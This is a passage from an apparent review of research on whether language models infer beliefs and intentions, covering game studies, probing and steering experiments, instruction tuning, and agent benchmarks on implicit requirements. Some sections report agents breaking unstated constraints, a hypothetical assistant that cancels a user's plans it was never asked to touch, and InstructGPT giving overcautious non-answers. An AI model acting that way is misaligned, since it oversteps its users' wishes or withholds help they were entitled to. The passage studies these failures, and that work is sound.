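| Llama 2 70B (base) | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B (tuned for chat) | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that counts moves | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Losses are measured relative to perfect play, so random play loses 1 point per round. The base model predicted almost every move but still played about as badly as random play. GPT-4 had a milder form of the same problem in the coordination game, where it failed to alternate even though it could predict the other player's pattern. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this problem as a gap between knowing and doing.

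In the Llama 2 family, tuning tended to make models worse at predicting the opponent but better at playing. Riemer and colleagues think this is because tuning rewards useful decisions and moves a model away from its original task of continuing text. A base model only continues the record of a game, and human players usually vary their moves, so its poor play may be a reasonable prediction of what some player would do. Predicting a constant move requires no insight into anyone's mind, as the simple program's score shows. The experiment is good evidence that a model can predict an opponent well and still play badly, but weaker evidence about whether models can act on more complicated beliefs.

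Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tested newer models in two games where the opponent adapts. In one, the player is an employee who chooses in each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns more by anticipating the employer, who is also trying to anticipate the employee. People believed that they were playing another person, but the opponent for both people and models was a computer program. In one condition, the researchers had models predict the employer's choice first, and the prediction determined their move:

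| Model | Average payoff, ordinary prompt | Average payoff, predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

GPT-5, and GPT-4.1 when it predicted first, did about as well as the 67 people who played. The others did worse. Of the older models, only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse, yet both earned much more when they predicted first. So they probably didn't improve just because they were reminded to use what they already knew about the employer. Groups that switched between working and shirking more often also tended to earn more, so the change in prompt may have helped partly by making some models less repetitive.

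In the second game, rock-paper-scissors, the opponents ranged from one that didn't try to anticipate the player to one that took account of what the player expected it to do. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than the 184 people who played. This is a big improvement on Llama 2's performance against an opponent that never changed its move. But a player could do well by learning the program's rules without thinking of it as having beliefs, so success in the game is only indirect evidence of theory of mind.

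### Telling, asking and staying silent

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game that depends more directly on what others know. The player, a teammate and their opponents are in a room where people come and go, put objects in containers and move them. At the end, one character has to name what is in a certain container, and a right answer earns their team a point. Before that, the player can tell someone what is inside, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point.

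Suppose the teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves, and someone then swaps the ball for a banana. If the teammate has to name what is in the box, the player should tell them about the banana. If nobody swapped the ball, the player should pass to save the half point. If an opponent has to answer, the player shouldn't help, although lying can also be a good move. The player never has to describe anyone's beliefs but must take them into account to choose well.

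Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to choose without first writing out their reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones matched people at judging what their teammate knew and whether another character was on their side. Adding irrelevant events to the story made little difference to these models, but adding more changes in what a character knew or believed made them perform worse. This suggests that they were tracking beliefs rather than just reacting to longer stories.

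Without written reasoning, every model still did poorly when the player's *own* knowledge might be out of date. In these scenarios, the player leaves the room while others are still inside, and should ask the teammate what is in the container now. This might be harder than recognising a teammate's mistaken belief, where the story describes the change that the teammate missed. Here the story mentions no change, so the player has to realise that one could have happened unseen. People did about as well on these scenarios as on the other tasks, though Ackerman tested only ten people, recruited from online groups interested in AI alignment.

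When models could reason in writing first, the best did almost perfectly on all the tasks, including those about their own knowledge. Reasoning helped most when models should have stayed silent. Without it, they tended to tell the person who was about to answer, even if that person already knew or was an opponent. Reasoning also made models more willing to lie to opponents and better at choosing when a lie was worth half a point.

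Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave models a list of beliefs to produce in people and let them move the people and objects. The models couldn't persuade anyone by talking, so they had to plan what each person would see. For instance, to make Sean believe that his book is in the box when it is in the basket, a model could put the book in the box while he watches, send him out and then move it to the basket. Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, such as making Olivia think that Liam thinks the machine is in the kitchen.

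Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. People's success rate varied less than any model's when the setting changed, for example from a hospital to a wedding. The comparison isn't exact, because people dragged objects around on a screen while models worked in text, and Slater and colleagues included only people who had passed two simple tasks. Both people and models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones, since creating a false belief usually requires hiding something.

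Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a story with questions to compare answering with acting on the same material. For goals involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times as high when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. The gap between saying what someone believes and using that knowledge had therefore nearly closed in one leading 2025 model but was still large in another, at least in a small world with clear goals. Neither was a base model, so the results don't show how much of this ability came from text prediction.

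## What models represent internally about intent and belief

A model can reach the same answer on a test by working out what someone wanted or by taking a shortcut, and its score doesn't show which it did. Some researchers have therefore looked at the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. They try to find a representation of a person's wish or belief in those numbers, then change the numbers to see whether the model's output changes too.

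### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. The activations for "tomorrow" in "I have an exam tomorrow" can therefore depend on the invitation that came earlier. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

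Suppose researchers want to know whether the activations contain the information that a reply is a refusal. They collect many replies, label each as a refusal or an acceptance, run them through the model and save the activations at the last token. They then train a probe on these activations and labels. The usual kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

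P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of the probe's weights, w·x is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. If there were only two activations, 1.5 and 1, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0, the total would be 2 and the probability 0.88. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. If the probe does well on replies it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about refusals in a form that is easy to extract.

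*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, uses an experiment on the board game Othello to illustrate what probes can reveal. Li and others trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. By probing its activations, they could still determine whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

### Why a probe can mislead, and what steering adds

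A probe may succeed by luck. With thousands of activations and only a hundred examples, some combination of activations will usually separate the examples even if that combination means nothing. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on new examples and by training it again with the labels shuffled, which shows how accurate it can be by luck alone. A probe may also succeed by detecting particular words. If every refusal in the examples contains "sorry", the probe can identify the refusals from that word alone.

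Goldstein and Levinstein note that the Othello probe might have extracted the list of moves from the activations, learned the rules during its own training and computed the board itself. This was a reasonable worry because Li's probes were more complicated than the formula above. Van Duijn and colleagues report that Nanda and others later showed that simple probes work too, as long as they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

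The model may compute the information without ever using it. Researchers can test for this by steering, which means changing the model's activations and checking whether its output changes to match. When Li and his co-workers changed the Othello model's activations as if a piece had been flipped, the model predicted moves that were legal on the changed board. In an earlier experiment of the same kind, OpenAI fixed the value of its sentiment neuron, which turned praise into complaint in the model's output.

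Steering can mislead as well, since a hard enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes. Researchers therefore compare the effect of steering in the chosen direction with that of equally large pushes in random directions. A direction that passes this test can affect the output, but may not do so without steering. Removing the direction from the activations and checking what the model can no longer do gives better evidence that the model relies on it.

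### Recognition or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used these methods to study communicative intent. People who share something they made sometimes want recognition and sometimes want criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects. The two messages in each pair had different openings, which showed what the sender wanted, but the same ending. In one pair, the first sender says they don't usually share what they make but are proud of this one. The second asks for bluntness and would rather hear about the flaws now. Both then write, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now."

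Kwon trained a probe on the activations just before the model's reply. Because both messages end in the same words, any difference at that point must come from what the model has carried forward from the opening. There were eight phrasings of each wish, and Kwon always tested the probe on a pair of phrasings it hadn't been trained on. A classifier that only counted the words in each message got 48% right, which is no better than guessing. The probe did much better on Qwen2.5-3B, a tuned model with 36 layers:

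| Layer | Probe | Best result with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 56% |
| 18 | 94% | 61% |
| 24 | 100% | 56% |

The improvement in later layers suggests the model was computing something from the opening. When Kwon deliberately used openings with telltale words, the probe was already right every time at layer 6.

The probe also reached 100% accuracy on five other tuned models, and 99% on the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only the senders who wanted criticism had asked for anything, so the probe might have been detecting requests. When Kwon rewrote the other messages to ask the reader to celebrate, the probe was still right about 90% to 100% of the time on four models, compared with 69% for counting words.

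However, these senders all say what they want. Recognising that two differently worded requests for bluntness mean the same thing requires a grasp of literal meaning, which a word-counting program lacks, but it doesn't require inferring an unstated intent. A further set of messages tested this inference by giving only the sender's circumstances. Someone whose birdhouse is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while someone who is about to put it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. The probe identified what the sender wanted 87% to 95% of the time across the six models, compared with 65% for counting words.

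The probe might also have been detecting warmth, since a birthday is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each wish, trained a probe on the warm ones and tested it on the neutral ones. The probe was right 83% of the time on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama 3.1 8B. The models seem to represent something about the wish apart from warmth, but warmth may account for part of the higher scores.

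### When the reply ignores the wish

Although the probe could identify perfectly what the sender wanted in Qwen2.5-3B, the model's replies often didn't match it. When senders wanted recognition, 35% of the replies offered feedback. In one of these, the model said it would love to read the person's short story and provide feedback.

Kwon then steered the model towards recognition at layer 30. A half-strength push raised the figure to 82% and a full-strength push to 98%, while a stronger one made the replies incoherent. The other models varied:

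| Model | Wish for recognition respected by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The failure was clear in the first three models and mostly absent in the rest. Size doesn't fully explain this, since Mistral 7B did better than a model twice as large. Kwon scored the replies automatically by looking for phrases that offer feedback. As a check, Kwon and two others rated 60 replies without knowing which came from the steered model. By their majority vote, steering Qwen2.5-3B raised the share of replies that respected the wish from 71% to 100%.

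None of 48 random pushes of the same size had as large an effect on either of the two Qwen models that Kwon checked. But the push towards recognition also affected replies to people who had asked for criticism. The proportion of these people who got any feedback fell from 77% to 7% on one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80% to 12% on the other, and from 68% to 42% on Llama. The push may have overridden the wish stated in the message, or it may just have suppressed feedback. Kwon rejects the second explanation because the steering direction was nearly perpendicular to another direction, which separated replies that offered feedback from those that didn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kwon estimated the other direction from a small number of replies, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, a badly estimated direction will be nearly perpendicular to almost any other.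 The evidence that the models represent the wish is therefore stronger than the evidence that steering works by changing that representation.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the figure at 67%, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. The model apparently represents the wish several layers before anything that affects the reply. Kwon cautions that the same gap might exist for information that models do act on, since the study had no such case for comparison.

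Ordinary instructions worked about as well as steering. Telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted raised the figure to 93%, while telling the model to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%, perhaps because the model treated this instruction as a reason to offer help.

The study has important limits. One independent researcher, Kwon, ran it and wrote the messages. Most of the messages follow templates, although a probe trained on those was right about all 23 freely written messages Kwon tried. The models are small, and a 32-billion-weight model that Kwon tested without steering complied with the wish 78% of the time. Kwon tried only two other pairs of intents. For people who wanted either to vent or to solve a problem, the results were similar, but the wording made the intent easier to identify. For people who wanted either support or practical help but never said which,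 the probe was right 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for counting words. Steering did no better than random pushes for this pair.

Kwon also investigated why some models act on the wish and others don't. Kwon predicted beforehand that in the three models that already acted on the wish, the wish's direction would line up more closely with the direction that produces an acknowledging first word. This was true of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but Phi-3.5-mini, which acted on the wish most often, had the weakest alignment of all six models. The result was inconclusive, so the difference remains unexplained.

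### Keeping a character's belief apart from the facts

Research on belief began earlier. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A co-worker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers trained two probes for each of the model's attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. One probe was trained to detect whether a statement about the jug was true, and the other to detect whether Noor believed it.

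In Mistral 7B, many attention heads contained information about what was really in the jug. Most contained none about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers identified it more than 80% of the time. Steering towards Noor's belief and away from the facts raised the model's score on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%. Its score when Noor had seen the swap fell from 95% to 85%, but it improved overall, answering both versions of a story correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%.

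The same method worked much less well on the other model, DeepSeek 7B. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right only 38% of the time, compared with 37% before. Steering had mostly made it favour the outdated answer. Van Duijn and colleagues add that Bortoletto and others found representations of belief in more models, but these were fragile. Changes in wording that shouldn't matter affected the representations of characters' beliefs much more than those of the facts.

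Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how the tuned version of Llama 3 70B finds its answer. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to their analysis, the model does the following:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second in the story.
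2. At each drink, it stores the marks of the character and object that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the matching drink, which is the second.
4. It uses the mark "second" to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers copied activations from a different story, in which the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying from late layers changed the model's answer to "tea". Copying from middle layers changed it to "beer", which was wrong for both stories but was the first drink mentioned in the original one. At the middle layers, the model had evidently represented the answer as "the first drink" and hadn't yet retrieved its name.

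If the story mentions that Bob can see what Carla does, the model stores a further mark and uses it to add her actions to what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues also suggest that training on prediction would favour this procedure because any detail might matter later in a text, and the stored marks make each one easy to find. They analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, 80 in all, so their account doesn't explain its mistakes.

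Steele and colleagues studied how models separate belief from reality. In their example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. They looked for parts of the activations that could change the model's answer when copied from one text into another. Copying one part at the colour word changed answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally. This part therefore stores a colour but doesn't determine whether it is the colour Anna believes the cup to be or its real colour.

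A separate part of the model's internal representation, at the end of the question, determined which colour the model gave. For example, when the researchers copied in this part from a text where someone believed that another object was green, the answer switched from the real colour, red, to the colour Anna believed it was, blue, and never became green. Removing this part from the base model OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the model normally relies on this part.

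The experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. The copying experiments place the choice between belief and reality at the question. Yet in one tuned model, a probe on the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word described Anna's belief or reality. Someone who had used only the probe might have concluded that the model separates the two at that word. These results all come from very simple texts, mostly about colours, and one of the secondary checks on the copying method failed on the Qwen models.

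### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Models seem to use the mechanism that keeps beliefs separate for other purposes too. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested models on texts about a flower that is red in reality but purple in a portrait, and on texts about dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. A part of the activations that selected the right colour in one kind of text also did so in the others, far better than random parts did. This held in three families of models, and belief didn't stand out from the rest.

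Sahin and colleagues found more overlap in how models answer false-belief questions. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the matching story, someone photographs the truck before it moves. They also used short Python programs that either copy a list or give it a second name, and then change the original. A separate copy keeps the old values, but if the list only has a second name, the change appears under both names.

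The researchers swapped the output of each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B between prompts to see which affected the answer. One group, mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, responded to whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date. Another group, in later layers, retrieved the answer. When the researchers changed the first group's signal, the later heads shifted their attention from the old location to the current one, or the reverse.

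They then steered the first group with directions estimated from each kind of task. The photograph direction had 111% of the belief direction's effect on answers about Alice's belief, and the Python direction had 75%. A model that had only memorised stories about people looking for things in the wrong place wouldn't be expected to behave like this. But the belief direction had only 68% of the photograph direction's effect on questions about photographs, and 36% of the Python direction's effect on programs, so there may also be mechanisms specific to each task.

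People seem to differ from models here. In brain imaging studies, the right temporoparietal junction responds much more when people think about false beliefs than when they think about false photographs. The usual interpretation is that people have mechanisms specialised for thinking about other minds.

### Whether general machinery can model a mind

One could conclude that these models don't represent minds at all. Photographs don't want or do anything, so a mechanism that handles Alice's belief the same way it handles a photograph may contain nothing about people. If so, a correct answer about where she will look shows only that the model can keep track of outdated records.

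A false belief is a kind of outdated record, and any system that tracks beliefs has to detect when they no longer match the facts. Learning to do this separately for people, pictures and programs would be wasteful. If understanding is an ability, a model can have it even if one of the components involved is useful elsewhere, just as a doctor can work out a dose with ordinary arithmetic. But the model has to combine that component with knowledge of how people form beliefs and act on them.

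A good test would use cases where beliefs and photographs behave differently. Suppose the friend with the exam took a picture of the timetable last week, and the exam has since been cancelled. The picture and the friend's belief are both out of date. If somebody phones to tell the friend, the belief changes but the picture doesn't, and the friend may now come out. A model that treated the belief exactly like the picture would still expect a refusal. Sahin and colleagues didn't test stories in which a character receives several updates like this. Models in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues did combine their general system of marks with information about who could see whom, which is the kind of knowledge about people that a model of belief needs.

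General machinery isn't enough by itself to track beliefs reliably. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found the shared mechanism in models with about 3 billion weights, and models of that size were still unreliable at working out what someone believes from what that person has seen. I would therefore treat the overlap as a finding about one component of belief tracking, and as a reason to give less weight to simple false-belief tasks. Sahin and colleagues didn't test whether the same heads are involved in attributing intentions or desires, so the overlap doesn't show how models infer wishes.

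### What prediction alone produces

Findings in base models are the most direct evidence, because a tuned model may have learned to represent what someone wants during its later training. Kwon's result of 99% in two base models is some of the best such evidence about intent, and Kwon presents it as support for Andreas's idea that predictors come to represent whoever wrote the text. But those messages stated the sender's wish. Kwon reports results for unstated wishes only in tuned models, so the most direct test, which would use unstated wishes in base models, is missing. On belief, much of the work by Steele and colleagues used base models, though those models often needed a few worked examples before they would answer properly. The studies by Zhu, Prakash and Sahin and their colleagues all used tuned models.

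Another approach is to follow a model through its training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used false-belief stories by Trott and colleagues to test versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages. They also tested the Pythia models, which had processed about a tenth as much text. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo model. The OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, but only late in training. Both size and a large amount of text seem to be necessary. The models generally learned to report basic facts, such as where an object was, before they learned to account for what a character knew.

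The improvement was also narrower than an average score suggests. When a character had missed the move, the larger OLMo models beat chance if the last sentence described where the character "thinks" the object is, but did worse than chance if it described where the character went to look for it. The person who moved the object always knows where it is, yet the 13-billion-weight model's answers about that person's belief depended partly on whether the other character had seen the move, so it wasn't keeping the two characters' beliefs fully separate.

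Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, traced the effect of "thinks" to a direction in the activations and confirmed by steering that the direction influenced the answers. The effect appeared while OLMo 2 was still training on prediction. Memorised answers can't explain it, because a search of the training data didn't find the stories. As the researchers point out, a writer who knew that a character was right would normally choose "knows", so the models had picked up an implicature of the sort Grice described. This makes the base models' false-belief scores weaker evidence that they track what characters have seen, but it suggests that they had learned something from prediction about why writers choose one word over another.

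Further training helped the 13-billion-weight OLMo model most with the stories it had done worst on, in which a character goes to look for an object without having seen it moved. The model may have learned something new about beliefs from this training, or become better at using what it had already learned. Probing the base and tuned versions on those stories, and on Kwon's messages with unstated wishes, would help to tell which.

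## How text predictors became assistants, and where assistants still misread requests

A base model can be good at predicting what people write and still be useless to someone who types a request. In *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (2022), Kahn reported an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Someone who typed "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" into GPT-3 might get back "Please explain the big bang to a six-year old". People first got around this by writing text that would naturally continue with what they wanted. Later, developers trained the models to respond to requests rather than continue the text.

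### Why a good prediction can be a bad answer

GPT-3's reply is a sensible prediction, because a line like this often comes from a list of exercises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the documents containing the line are lists and 20% are forum posts by people who want an answer. The next line is another request in 95% of the lists and 5% of the posts. The model should then write another request with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

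Now suppose the user first writes, "My daughter keeps asking about this." A sentence like that comes before the request in 1 in 1,000 lists and 1 in 10 forum posts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the document is a list falls to (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 4%. The probability of another request falls to about 8%. The model's weights haven't changed, but the text now contains better evidence about who is writing and why.

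So a base model that answers a request with more requests may be quite good at inferring intent. It infers the intent of the text's most likely author, and someone compiling a list of exercises would follow one exercise with another, rather than with an explanation of Apollo 11. Nothing in the model's training has taught it that a real person is waiting for a reply.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes real examples of GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of answering it. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story requests. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options. It did answer the code question on roughly half of its attempts, so it had some ability to answer, but this showed only when it happened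 to continue the text with an answer.

### From prompts to instructions

In 2019, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, described GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that learned from about eight million web pages. These pages happen to demonstrate many tasks. One demonstrates translation by quoting a man who hates the word "perfume" and thinks it sounds better in French, as "parfum". Radford and his co-authors speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform such tasks "in order to better predict them". This is one of the early statements about text prediction that came closest to what later happened.

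"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested whether GPT-2 would summarise a news article followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which often introduces a summary online. GPT-2's output scored 21.4 for overlap with the wording of human-written summaries, compared with 15.0 without the cue. The cue clearly moved the output closer to a summary, but three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so GPT-2 had apparently recognised the task without being able to do it well.

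GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it prompts containing worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by an unfinished one to complete. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. Examples generally helped larger models more. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Later research found that examples with random answers can help as much as correct ones, at least with yes-or-no replies, which suggests that recognition accounts for a large part of the benefit.

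Prompts like these put the burden of being understood on the user, who has to know what sort of document would contain the desired answer. OpenAI's next step was to change the model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and made InstructGPT from GPT-3 as follows:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to some 13,000 prompts, many of them from OpenAI's customers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these responses.
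2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses by the models. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings.
3. On a further 31,000 prompts, the researchers trained the model from step 1 to write responses that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model gives each response a score r. The probability that a contractor prefers response A to response B is then 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB)), so a response that scores two points higher should win 88% of the time.

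Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt with examples. These comparisons measure how useful a response is, so GPT-3 loses whenever it continues a list instead of answering. The contractors hadn't written the requests, so they had to guess what each customer wanted. They skipped very unclear requests and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. InstructGPT therefore learned to satisfy the contractors' interpretations of requests, which may differ from what the customers meant.

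### Whether tuning selects the ability or adds it

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Its reason is that tuning used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training. Ouyang and colleagues put the full tuning procedure at 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for GPT-3.

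InstructGPT's behaviour outside its tuning data is better evidence. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet the model could write the French story about the frog and answer questions about code. Tens of thousands of English examples could hardly have taught it French, so it must have drawn on what it learned from prediction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) found a similar pattern when models were asked to remove offensive words from a sentence in response to written feedback. At 175 billion weights, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and InstructGPT 35.6%, while the smallest versions of both succeeded less than 2% of the time. Success on this task depended on size and hardly at all on tuning. The high scores of newer base models on indirect replies also fit this view.

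Some results are harder to explain by selection alone. Ouyang and colleagues also tuned two other versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from public collections of language tasks. These models had learned to follow instructions too, but contractors preferred InstructGPT to one of them 78% of the time and to the other 79%. If tuning only switched a model into answering mode, the choice of examples should have mattered less. InstructGPT evidently learned something from its examples about what OpenAI's customers asked for and what contractors considered a good answer.

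InstructGPT also picked up some of the contractors' less useful preferences. Its answer to a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin was that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that contractors had been rewarding caution. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT generated a serious explanation. Someone who asks that is probably joking or testing the model, but tuning had not trained InstructGPT to detect this.

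The share of computing power is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, since a short period of training can change behaviour greatly. Most plausibly, prediction supplied most of the ability to work out what a request means, while tuning taught the model whose wishes to serve and what would satisfy them. This applies to models from 2022. Developers have since added other kinds of training. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, in which a model is rewarded when its code passes tests. A current assistant may owe more of its ability to training that came after prediction.

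### Three ways to get a request wrong

When InstructGPT came out, Sutskever said that AI systems would increasingly need to follow their operators' intentions, "stated and unstated", according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Assistants can still miss unstated intentions. For example, if an assistant asks whether to book a table for tonight and the user replies, "I have an exam tomorrow," it may not recognize that the user is probably declining.

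| Failure | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| It doesn't infer the intent | Wishes the user luck and books the table |
| It infers the intent but doesn't act on it | Could explain that the user is declining, but books the table anyway |
| It acts on an intent the user doesn't have | Books nothing, and cancels the user's plans for the rest of the week |

The user sees the same unwanted booking in the first two rows, so telling the cases apart requires questioning the model or looking inside it, as Kwon did when finding small models that represented a wish for recognition but then offered criticism. More context should help an assistant that misses the intent, but not one that has inferred it and fails to act on it. An assistant that invents permissions needs to check more readily.

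### Requirements that nobody states

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to a simulated phone or similar device. A user might ask the model to delete old documents to free up space, expecting it to keep active projects and files with no backup. The request doesn't mention these exceptions, but the model can find them by checking the device before it acts. Other requests involve the needs of a user with poor eyesight, or privacy, as when a user asks the model to forward an email thread that contains internal remarks about prices.

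The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This is a poor guide to how often it would fail an ordinary user, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately made the scenarios hard, revising drafts until a model failed and discarding any scenario that all the leading models passed. But they kept only scenarios that at least one model could pass, and two experts checked that most people would share the hidden requirements. The failures are therefore good evidence that leading models of early 2026 sometimes missed things they could have found out.

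A model may do better if it has to consider the user's purpose before it answers. *AURA* (2026) used 100 questions that hid a need behind their literal wording. For example, someone who asks where a thing is may want to know whether it is available. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting the hidden need when it took the questions literally, 0.73 when it answered normally and 0.80 when it explicitly inferred the intent first. In a smaller trial with 25 questions, supplying the correct intent raised the score only from 0.80 to 0.86, so much of the remaining shortfall must have come from how the model used the intent. The same small model marked the answers, so the scores are rough.

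*Ask Before You Answer* (2026) tested a related method on four leading models, using chats, posts and logs from everyday life. Most of what a correct reply had to contain was implicit in this material. Before replying, the model writes questions about the particular request and uses them to find evidence. This method solved more tasks than the others it was compared with, and the gain was on implicit requirements. Checking the answer afterwards contributed little. The models could evidently find much of what the request left out, but didn't reliably look for it unless prompted.

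### When an assistant should ask

Sometimes the missing information isn't anywhere that an assistant can look. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, studied this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version gave full instructions, and the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. In a task about counting the lines in a file, for instance, the ambiguous goal was a "suitable summary", and the version with no goal just named the file. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools), three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs:

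| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents that knew the rules nearly always followed them. When nobody stated the rules, agents finished just as many tasks but broke at least one rule in every task they finished. Huang and colleagues scored every agent against the full instructions, so an agent could lose marks for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing. The result is good evidence that users should state their constraints, but weak evidence that agents are bad at inferring them.

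Asking would have been the right response in many of these runs. But nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually counted as a failure. To estimate the effect of a reply, Huang and colleagues gave each run that asked a question the average score of the same system with full instructions. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing.

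We can also estimate from these gains how often the agents asked. Asking can add at most one success per run, so they must have asked in at least 24% of the runs with a missing goal. With missing constraints, a gain of 3.2 points at the usual success rate of about 76% implies that they asked in only about 4% of runs. This difference makes sense, because an agent can't get far without a goal, but it can keep working without a constraint and may then do something the user would have forbidden.

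The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, they asked in 26.6% of runs with NullClaw and in about 9% to 11% with the other three harnesses. Models that did well with clear instructions didn't always do well with vague ones. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 succeeded most often with full instructions but least often without them, and this order didn't change when Huang and colleagues gave agents credit for asking.

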